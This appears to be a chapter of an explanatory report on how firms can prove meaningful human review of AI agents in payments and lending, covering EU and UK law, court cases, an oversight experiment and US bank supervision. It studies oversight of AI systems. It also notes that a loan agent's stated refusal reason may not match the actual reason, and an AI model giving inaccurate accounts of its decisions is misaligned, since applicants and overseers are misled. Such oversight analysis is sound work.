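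Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different decision. A reviewer needs all four. An experienced accountant who sees only the agent's summary can't find an error that the summary leaves out. An accountant who sees everything but needs a manager's permission to reject an invoice may stop asking for it.

### Records that could prove each condition

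| Condition | Useful record | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A copy of what the screen showed, and a log of the documents the reviewer opened | Opening a purchase order does not prove that the reviewer read it |
| Competence | Results on test invoices for which the company knows the right answer | A good result in January says little about a tired reviewer in June |
| Time | The number of invoices per shift and the time spent on each | A window may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch |
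| Authority | A written power to reject, and rejections that actually stopped payments | Managers can discourage rejections without writing anything down |

Companies tend to keep better records of the authority they give reviewers than of how reviewers use it. The distributor's best evidence that its reviewers used their authority is the 40 invoices they changed. If the software held those payments and no manager released them later, the reviewers could overrule the agent in practice. The 40 changes are much weaker evidence that the reviewers had enough information or time to check the other 3,960 invoices.

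### Approving payments and watching them

The reviewers work in a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. The company has to show that each approval came before the payment, that the software would have held the payment without approval, and that the reviewer met the four conditions. Timestamps from the payment software and the bank can show whether the approval came first. An auditor can check that the software holds unapproved payments by trying to release a test payment without approval.

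The other 36,000 payments could at most have had a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Since nobody approves individual payments, the evidence has to show who was on duty, what they saw on the screen, which alerts arrived, what they did about them, whether the stop control worked, and whether there was still time to act. If the distributor sends its payments to the bank at 6 p.m., a watcher can cancel a bad one at 5 p.m., but by the next morning the company may have to ask the supplier for its money back.

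The distributor could measure this with a drill. The agent makes about 570 automatic payments on an average working day, or roughly 70 an hour. If the distributor simulates a burst of duplicate payments in a test copy of the system and the watcher takes three hours to stop it, the live agent would have ordered about 210 payments in that time. A finance chief who only reads a weekly total is not on the loop, because most of the week's payments have left the bank before she sees it.

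### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law has a test for human involvement, but only for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article will rarely affect the distributor's payments because most of its suppliers are companies, but a bank that uses AI to refuse loans to individuals has to account for it.

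In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores automatically and supplies them to lenders. The lender makes the final decision, so it was unclear whether the score itself was a decision. As PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains, the court held that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) traces this to the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The EU court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

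A loan officer's signature on every refusal does not by itself take the score outside Article 22, because the legal question is how far the outcome depends on the score. If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the high refusal rate suggests that the bank draws strongly on the score, even if its officers read every file carefully and agreed with the score because it was right.

### Two rulings on the same review procedure

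Evidence of human review can matter a great deal in court, as a dispute between Uber and four of its drivers shows. Uber closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such cases under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

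In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who assisted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding.

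The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview is good evidence partly because the driver can confirm or deny that it took place. However, a company can interview someone with no intention of changing its decision.

In auditing terms, the lower court accepted a description of the control's design, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the control had operated. The distributor could fail in the same way if it produced a procedure requiring reviewers to check every purchase order but no evidence that they had.

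In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated account closures and suspensions between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated permanent closures and says its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* noted in October. The disagreement over permanent closures is partly factual, so records from the time could decide it.

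### The British test

Britain has replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and that they apply only to decisions taken from 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

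The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains what this requires in *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Although the definition does not mention time, volume was a large part of the problem at the employers the ICO examined. Most of these employers thought their managers were making the decisions, but the managers often concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest.

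In the ICO's worked example, software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Training certificates and access rights would show that the manager was able to review the candidates, but not whether the review happened. The same process can involve meaningful review for successful candidates and none for rejected ones. A bank's loan officers could easily fall into the same habit with low credit scores.

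The ICO also says that helping to design or configure a system is not enough, because that work happens long before the decision and cannot change a particular outcome. On this point, the ICO's test is stricter than the audit test. An auditor might accept that people control 36,000 payments by choosing a good threshold and checking how it performs. If the 36,000 decisions were loan refusals instead, choosing the threshold would not count as meaningful involvement in any of them.

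Human involvement has to take place while the organisation is making the decision, so a review that happens only after a complaint would not count. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls such a review human intervention, one of the safeguards for people who have already received a solely automated decision.

The details could still change. The ICO published its revised guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026 and said it would inform a statutory code (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

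Both legal systems give companies a reason to exaggerate human review. In Britain, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person was meaningfully involved. In the Amsterdam cases, the court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) objects in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. A bank that overstates its review might also avoid explaining the score, which is another reason to ask for evidence of what its reviewers did.

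### An experiment with banking and recruitment professionals

The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for EU institutions, notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against risks such as algorithmic bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to test whether human involvement prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

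The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and decide how much money to return to a lender. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well each person would perform as an employee or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 477 from the generic one.

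The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI, which favoured men, were biased against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Human oversight therefore did not remove the AI's bias, and the professionals' own preferences about nationality persisted even with the fair AI.

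This wasn't because they accepted whatever the AI recommended. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice even when it is good. The opposite is automation bias, accepting such advice without enough checking.

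A company therefore can't prove that review was meaningful by showing that its reviewers often disagree with the AI. The professionals disagreed constantly, yet the biased AI still influenced them. The 13 participants interviewed afterward tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

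The experiment is limited evidence about the distributor. Choosing between two applicants takes judgement, while whether an invoice has already been paid is a matter of fact. The stakes were small, with bankers earning €4.40 on average. The researchers also measured how far the AI influenced choices, not how many specific errors the professionals caught.

Reviewers of routine work may stop noticing mistakes by models that are usually right. Bank leaders are starting to worry about this, according to Crosman (2026) in *Another potential AI problem*. Auditors have had similar concerns since at least 2021, when, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the IAASB advised them on how to address automation bias when using automated tools. These are warnings rather than measurements, so a company needs to find out how its own reviewers behave.

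### Why a 99% approval rate proves nothing

The distributor's reviewers approved 99% of the invoices that reached them. This could be because they were rubber-stamping or because the agent's work was good. If 1% of the 4,000 invoices were wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject those 40 and approve the other 3,960.

| Reviewers | Wrong invoices among the 4,000 | Wrong invoices caught | Correct invoices rejected | Approved unchanged |
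|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 40 | 0 | 3,960 |
| Catch 30% of errors | 133 | 40 | 0 | 3,960 |
| Reject 40 at random | 40 | Probably 0 or 1 | 39 or 40 | 3,960 |

The approval rate depends on the share of invoices that are wrong (e), the share of wrong invoices that reviewers catch (d), and the share of correct invoices that they reject (f). It equals 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f. The approval rate alone can't determine all three, and only d and f describe the quality of the review.

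A high approval rate can still be a reason to look further, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the review was genuine. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Such reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated.

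The most direct evidence comes from checking the approved invoices again. If the reviewers caught 40 errors and missed 93, as in the second row of the table, an independent accountant who re-matched 150 randomly chosen approvals would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missed error. But re-matching takes skilled labour and can't show why the reviewers missed those errors.

### Planted errors

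A company can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose the distributor's internal auditors slip 40 faulty invoices in among the 4,000 real ones that reviewers receive during the quarter, and the reviewers catch 12. Their detection rate is 30%. Airport security services use the same method when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

With only 40 planted invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Even 45% would be hard to describe as an effective control, so the test is precise enough to show a problem.

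Estimating how many errors the reviewers missed also helps. If all 40 of their changes to real invoices corrected real errors, and they catch 30% of errors, the 4,000 invoices contained about 133 errors and the reviewers approved about 93 of them. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

The 30% detection rate changes how much of the loss the company can attribute to the new threshold. Suppose again that all 212 duplicates scored from 0.90 up to 0.95, so that the old threshold would have sent them to the reviewers. At that rate, the reviewers would have caught about 64 and approved 148. The old threshold would have saved roughly $570,000 of the $1.9 million, leaving a loss of about $1.3 million. The unapproved change on 14 May would remain a serious failure, but most of the loss would have happened without it.

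But an average can hide large differences. If half the planted invoices were duplicates and the reviewers caught only two of those 20, the relevant rate for this loss is 10%. At that rate, they would have caught about 21 of the 212 duplicates.

Tests that use planted errors are also easy to manipulate. Managers who want a good score can plant obvious mistakes, such as a million-dollar invoice for paper clips, or warn the reviewers that a test is coming. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fake suppliers. They can also catch every planted error by rejecting every invoice, so the company must also count the correct invoices they reject. Someone outside the payment team should choose the errors, record them in a dated list before they enter the queue, and decide in advance what detection rate counts as a failure.

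The distributor has to make sure that it never pays a planted invoice or leaves one in its accounts. It also has to run the tests throughout the period. If it starts them in July, after everyone has heard about the duplicates, the reviewers may be far more careful than they were in May.

### Time, reasons and reversals

Time per item is easier to measure, and short times are more informative than long ones. If it takes 20 seconds to open the purchase order and the delivery record, a reviewer who approves an invoice in five seconds has probably not compared them. A reviewer who takes longer may have been on the telephone, or may know that the company measures time and leave each invoice open for a minute before approving it.

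A short approval time can be misleading, because a reviewer may check 20 invoices first and then approve them all within a minute. A log of which documents the reviewer opened, and when, would help to distinguish this from careless clicking, but it would not record checks made on paper.

The two reviewers at the distributor had enough time on average. Each handled about 32 invoices a working day, which leaves roughly 15 minutes per invoice if they had no other duties. But if the agent sent 600 invoices in the last two days of June, the time condition may have failed on those days, and a quarterly average would not show it.

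A recorded reason such as "Delivery note shows 40 boxes, invoice charges for 48" shows an auditor what the reviewer compared. If the reason includes a relevant fact that was missing from the agent's summary, that is good evidence of a real review, because the reviewer must have looked elsewhere to find it.

But reviewers can copy a standard sentence or ask a language model to write a convincing one. Requiring a reason for every approval would probably encourage this. The distributor could instead require a reason for each change and for a random sample of approvals, chosen after the reviewer has opened the invoice. In the forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Remy Wehrung expects companies to use AI systems to collect evidence of oversight automatically. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such a system can verify that a review step happened but can't supply the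 reviewer's reasoning if nobody recorded it.

Reversals show whether reviewers were right when they disagreed with the agent. Suppose suppliers later accept 36 of the 40 changes and issue corrected invoices. The reviewers were right in 90% of the cases where they intervened, which is good evidence of competence and authority. Because the other four changes were mistakes, the estimated number of errors in the queue also falls from 133 to 120.

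The share of reviewers' reversals that were correct leaves out every decision they approved. Reviewers can keep a perfect record by intervening only when an error is obvious, and managers can improve the figure if they decide which reversals were correct. An outside party such as the supplier is a better judge, although a supplier that wants to keep a double payment has no reason to report it.

Lenders have a harder time checking whether a reviewer was right to overrule the AI. If a loan officer overrules it to grant a loan, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if the officer overrules it to refuse one, the bank may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank will therefore have much better data on reversals that led to approvals than on those that led to refusals, and the people with the strongest complaints are among the applicants who were refused.

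### Approving each output or answering for the process

Some people think the best proof of control is a named person's approval of each significant decision. They would ask the distributor for the reviewer's name, the exact payment, what the reviewer saw, and proof that the approval came before the payment. Such approvals can stop an error before the money leaves, give anyone harmed by a decision a particular person to question, and make it harder for a company to blame "the system".

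A firm whose agents place millions of trades a day plainly cannot have people review them all, which is the usual objection to human review. The objection is less convincing for the distributor. At three minutes each, its 36,000 automatic payments would take 1,800 hours a quarter to review, or about four more full-time reviewers, which might look cheap compared with $1.9 million in duplicates. A better objection is that reviewers who catch 30% of errors would still approve most of the duplicates, and each approval would carry a reviewer's name.

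Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before using the technology.

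This view calls for different evidence: an owner with real authority, tests before launch, approval of the threshold, monitoring of results, and action when they get worse. It suits the payment case well because the pattern of duplicates after 14 May would be much easier to see across all the payments. Someone looking at invoice 7731 alone might see a genuine supplier, a correct amount and a matching order.

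Drawing on an experiment, the Joint Research Centre's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. This system would monitor the combined results of people and AI, let reviewers explain why they overrode a recommendation, and give them data on their own performance and biases. The experiment supports the criticism of individual review better than it supports this remedy, which the researchers did not test.

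Responsibility for a whole process can also become a formality. According to the article on Mondaq, knowledge of AI systems and accountability for them are typically spread across departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk. A named executive might then be accountable for the payment process without knowing that anyone had changed the threshold. Critics of process responsibility can fairly ask which decisions that executive actually examined.

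Companies can combine the two. The distributor could require named approval for decisions with large or lasting effects, such as a new threshold, a change to a supplier's bank account or a payment of $25,000 or more. It could rely on a weekly search for duplicates for the smaller payments, with an owner who must act on the results. The owner could also judge how reliable the reviewers' approvals are from the share of planted errors they catch. If that share fell below a limit fixed in advance, say 80%, the owner would have to reduce the reviewers' workload, retrain them or add another check.

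The law limits a company's choice of evidence for decisions about individuals. Suppose a bank's loan officers catch 95% of planted errors, but nobody reads the file of one applicant whom the AI rejects. The detection rate is good evidence that the bank's process works, but no human was involved in that applicant's refusal. In Britain, the bank would therefore still owe the applicant the safeguards for a solely automated decision.

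## What United States supervisors ask banks to show

US bank supervisors address AI mostly through guidance, which a bank may depart from without penalty. The legal duties they can enforce are older and rarely mention AI. A bank that confuses the guidance with these duties could document its models extensively and still be unable to tell a customer why it refused a loan.

Suppose a national bank with $40 billion in assets uses the same payment agent as the distributor and has the same problems in a quarter, with 212 duplicate payments and a threshold change that nobody can prove was approved. The bank also uses a loan agent, built on a language model, that reads personal loan applications and grants or refuses them. Its supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and examines national banks.

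### The 2026 guidance on models

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, was the main American text on this subject until April 2026. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

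Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex method or system that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is therefore a model. The rule that pays an invoice if its score is at least 0.90 probably isn't, although the bank could dispute that if it had used statistics to choose the threshold.

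The agencies kept the central idea of SR 11-7, "effective challenge", under which people should analyse a model critically throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. These conditions resemble the ones for meaningful review, but they apply to the model as a whole, so a bank could meet them without anyone looking at a single loan file. The best evidence of effective challenge is probably an objection followed by a change. If no objection has ever led to a change, the models may be very good or the people challenging them may have no influence.

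SR 26-2 is much less demanding about documentation than SR 11-7 was. SR 11-7 warned that managing model risk would be ineffective without adequate documentation. It asked for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, its limits and its assumptions. SR 26-2 has only two sentences on the subject, which say that documentation "helps to support" good management, for example by keeping track of recommendations, responses and exceptions. It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model, who are the people control evidence is meant for.

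The agencies also state in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under SR 11-7, examiners had issued formal findings over gaps such as missing validation documents. According to a footnote in SR 26-2, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management.

Another footnote matters more for the bank's two agents because it excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The bank therefore still has to choose controls for its agents, with less help from the guidance.

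The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Banks could respond by describing the evidence they are able to produce, but such a request only collects opinions, so they would not learn from it how much evidence is enough.

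### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for examining banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, including invoice agents. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and SR 26-2 the source of principles for other models.

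| System at the bank | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula that predicts defaults | Applies | Less applicable |
| Language model that scores invoices | Does not apply | Applies |
| Rule that pays at 0.90 or above | Probably does not apply | Applies as part of the agent |
| Loan agent | Does not apply | Applies |

The framework binds nobody outside the OCC. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. Banks probably will anyway, since examiners are likely to base their questions on it. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks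 the force of a rule.

The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. How strict they are depends on what the system can do rather than how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Such rules-based software mostly falls outside the April definition of a model, so a bank that controlled only its "models" would miss it.

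Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. They include the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers, how much the system does by itself, how well the bank can explain the system, and what the system has permission to do. The payment agent would rank as fairly high risk because it moves money that the bank may struggle to recover. The loan agent would rank as high risk because of how a refusal affects the applicant. The OCC calls the framework's method for sorting uses into risk tiers illustrative, and it does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk.

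### Human approval and human monitoring under the framework

As Morrison Foerster summarises them, the OCC's definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls are close to definitions auditors could test. On-the-loop monitoring generally requires the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

A job description could prove the authority, but "practical ability" is harder to prove and requires something like the timed drill with simulated duplicates.

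A bank may adjust the amount of human involvement to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes. These factors can conflict. The payment agent made 36,000 automatic payments in a quarter. That volume is a reason not to have a person approve each payment, but it also meant that a small error rate produced 212 duplicates. If the bank writes down its reasons for choosing a level of human involvement before the quarter starts, an examiner can judge that choice separately from the quarter's results.

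The OCC also suggests that a bank may document an agent's purpose before deployment and again after any material change. The document would state what the agent should and should not do, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it. This is prospective recording, although the OCC does not use that term. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 was arguably a material change, because the agent then paid invoices that people would otherwise have reviewed. An examiner could reasonably ask for the revised document and check whether it is dated before 14 May.

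### What an examiner could ask for

The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance, which the OCC describes as evidence that controls continue to work, comes closest to what auditors call operating effectiveness. It has four components: testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. A well-written policy would do little for a bank under this heading, though it would help under purpose.

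An examiner might ask questions like these about the payment agent, based on the OCC's considerations. The records in the last column are examples of useful answers, not a list from the OCC.

| Consideration | Question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | What could the agent pay by itself on 14 May? | The dated statement of purpose then in force |
| Accountability | Who could approve a new threshold, and did they? | The approvals register |
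| Human monitoring | Could anyone have stopped the duplicates in time? | Results of a timed drill |
| Performance | Did anyone look for rare but costly errors? | Weekly searches for duplicates, with follow-up |
| Vendor risk | Which model version scored each invoice? | The version number stored with each score |
| Resilience | Could the bank suspend the agent and still pay its suppliers? | A test of the fallback process |
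| Independent challenge | Did anyone outside the payments team question the threshold? | An internal audit report and management's reply |

The question about rare errors reflects the OCC's suggestion that banks monitor both average performance and infrequent events that could do serious harm. The payment agent did well on average, since 99.4% of its automatic payments were not duplicates, so a dashboard that showed only this average would have indicated no problem all quarter.

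The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states in a footnote that "the content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". A bank's examiner should not accept that sentence in a loan file, because it omits who the person was, what they saw and what they changed. The OCC is in a stronger position than the distributor because a named official, James Gallagher, signed the framework. His signature establishes who is accountable for the text, but not how carefully anyone reviewed it.

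Examiners began asking questions without waiting for the framework. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz, citing Reuters, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every routine examination, particularly its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The agencies treated these discussions mainly as fact-finding and had not required specific practices. According to Schroeder, they have asked which advanced models banks use, what limits banks place on them and how banks monitor them. A bank using the payment agent could easily cite the $25,000 limit, but the threshold would be awkward to discuss because the bank would have to explain how it came to change.

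The OCC plans to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. A bank that uses it to design its controls should keep a copy of the version it used. Otherwise, an examiner in 2028 might judge a decision from 2026 by considerations added after the decision was made.

### The playbook for state examiners

Most American banks have a state charter rather than one from the OCC. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect AI. The playbook came out seven weeks before the OCC's framework and covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

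Both texts are aids for examiners and use risk tiers. The playbook has the advantage of naming documents an examiner may request, so a bank can check in advance whether it has them. The OCC's framework often uses "may" and "could", and it gives a bank more to consider but fewer documents to collect. Neither text guarantees that a particular file will satisfy a particular examiner.

The playbook may matter most to small banks. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks above $30 billion, so a small state bank with an AI loan agent is outside its usual audience in both size and technology. By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving banks and other financial firms more concrete expectations about documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

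### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which is binding law rather than guidance, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must contain the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

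An applicant can sue over a breach of the Act for actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. Class actions have a separate cap. The Act also covers credit for businesses, although larger businesses have weaker rights to a notice. If the bank refused the distributor a credit line, the distributor could ask for the reasons in writing.

A lender's use of AI does not change any of this. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that lenders cannot pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it does not accurately describe why they refused credit. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide from a business that sells compliance templates, treats the circular as still in force after the April changes and applicable to models of any complexity. The circular is only an interpretation, so if the bureau withdrew it, the bank would still owe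 its applicants specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

With an old-fashioned scorecard, a lender can calculate the reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a method that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who reached the pass mark or slightly exceeded it. Suppose the pass mark is 155:

| Factor | Average of those who just passed | This applicant | Shortfall |
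|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Debts relative to income | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 27 | None |
| Total | 160 | 120 | |

The applicant scored 120 and lost most of the missing points on payment history, so payment history is the principal reason. Anyone with the scorecard and the application can repeat the calculation years later and get the same answer.

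### Why an agent's log may not contain the reason

The loan agent does not score applications with points. Its log might show that it opened the application, a credit report and three bank statements, wrote "income too low for the requested amount", and refused the loan. An engineer could use this log to check whether the software worked, but it doesn't show which documents determined the outcome. The sentence about income is the agent's own explanation and may not give the actual reason for the refusal.

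The bank could test the stated reason by changing one fact at a time. Suppose it runs the original application 50 times and the agent refuses it 48 times. When the bank raises the applicant's income to a comfortable level, the agent still refuses 46 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the bank instead removes a late payment from the credit report, the agent refuses only nine times. The late payment seems to matter far more than the income, so a notice giving low income as the principal reason would probably be wrong.

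This test has limits. The agent might refuse the altered application because the higher income no longer matches the bank statements. Testing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination. Finally, the test has to use the same model version, prompt and documents as the real decision, and a bank that waits until an applicant sues may be testing a different system.

The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by having the language model read the documents and a scorecard make the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard's points, as before. The model could still misread a document and report a late payment that never happened. But the notice would list payment history as the reason, so the applicant could spot the mistake and dispute it, which would be hard to do with a vague notice.

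Adding a loan officer doesn't remove the problem either. Under the commentary, if a person makes the decision by judgement, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If a lender combines scoring with judgement, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the loan agent recommends refusal and the officer confirms it after ten seconds without opening the file, the officer has no reasons to report except the agent's, so the problem remains. In the United States, the bank must give specific reasons whether or not a person is involved, whereas under the British and European rules on automated decisions, meaningful human involvement can change a firm's obligations to the applicant.

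An accurate notice explaining why a bank refused an applicant does not prove that people controlled the decision, because a fully automated scorecard can produce accurate notices without anyone reviewing its decisions. The notice proves only that the bank could identify why its system refused the applicant. A bank that can't do this will also have trouble showing that anybody checked whether the refusal was right.

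Regulation B also generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information it used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A vendor that deletes an agent's logs after 30 days could therefore put the bank in breach if those logs hold the only copy of information the agent used to evaluate an application. The distributor's vendor deleted the payment agent's notes after 30 days, which hurt the investigation but didn't break any lending law.

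Good control evidence can also protect a lender. Under Regulation B, a faulty notice is not a violation if it resulted from an inadvertent error, such as a clerical or electronic one. The lender must demonstrate that the error was unintentional and occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it, and must correct it as soon as possible after discovering it. Testing a sample of refusal reasons every month would help a bank show that it had such procedures. If it relied on the agent's stated reasons without checking them, it would find it hard to argue that a wrong one was a clerical error.

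### Unsafe or unsound practices

The federal banking agencies can also act against conduct that no specific rule forbids. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, they can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice and, in serious cases, impose fines or remove executives. Courts have commonly described such a practice as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could expose the bank to abnormal loss if it continued.

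The Act also lets the agencies set basic safety and soundness standards. Existing standards call for internal controls suited to the bank's size and activities, including clear lines of authority and adequate procedures to safeguard assets. If a bank falls short, its agency can demand a plan to fix the problem, and can issue an order if the bank doesn't submit or follow the plan. These standards apply whether or not the payment agent is a "model". The question would be whether a bank has clear lines of authority when anyone with a shared login can lower a payment threshold.

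It is less certain how far examiners will press such a point. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit supervisory lookbacks. The duplicates cost $1.9 million, or about 0.005% of the bank's $40 billion in assets, so an examiner following these standards may mention the missing approval without pursuing it. The examiner would have a stronger case if the same shared login could also change the limits in the bank's loan or trading systems, because the possible loss would then be much larger than the actual one.

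One inaccurate refusal notice on a $10,000 loan can therefore break the law, while a control failure that lost $1.9 million may lead only to a conversation. A bank should probably improve the loan agent's records first, even though the payment agent lost the money.

Some bank groups face more exact duties elsewhere, such as the SEC's rules on how broker-dealers store their records.

### Flexible guidance or too little guidance

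American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 for creating room for responsible innovation. The article also supports the OCC's decision to drop SR 11-7, which suited deterministic statistical models but left banks unsure how to comply when they used language models. For example, an annual validation requirement would be of little use if the vendor replaced the model every month.

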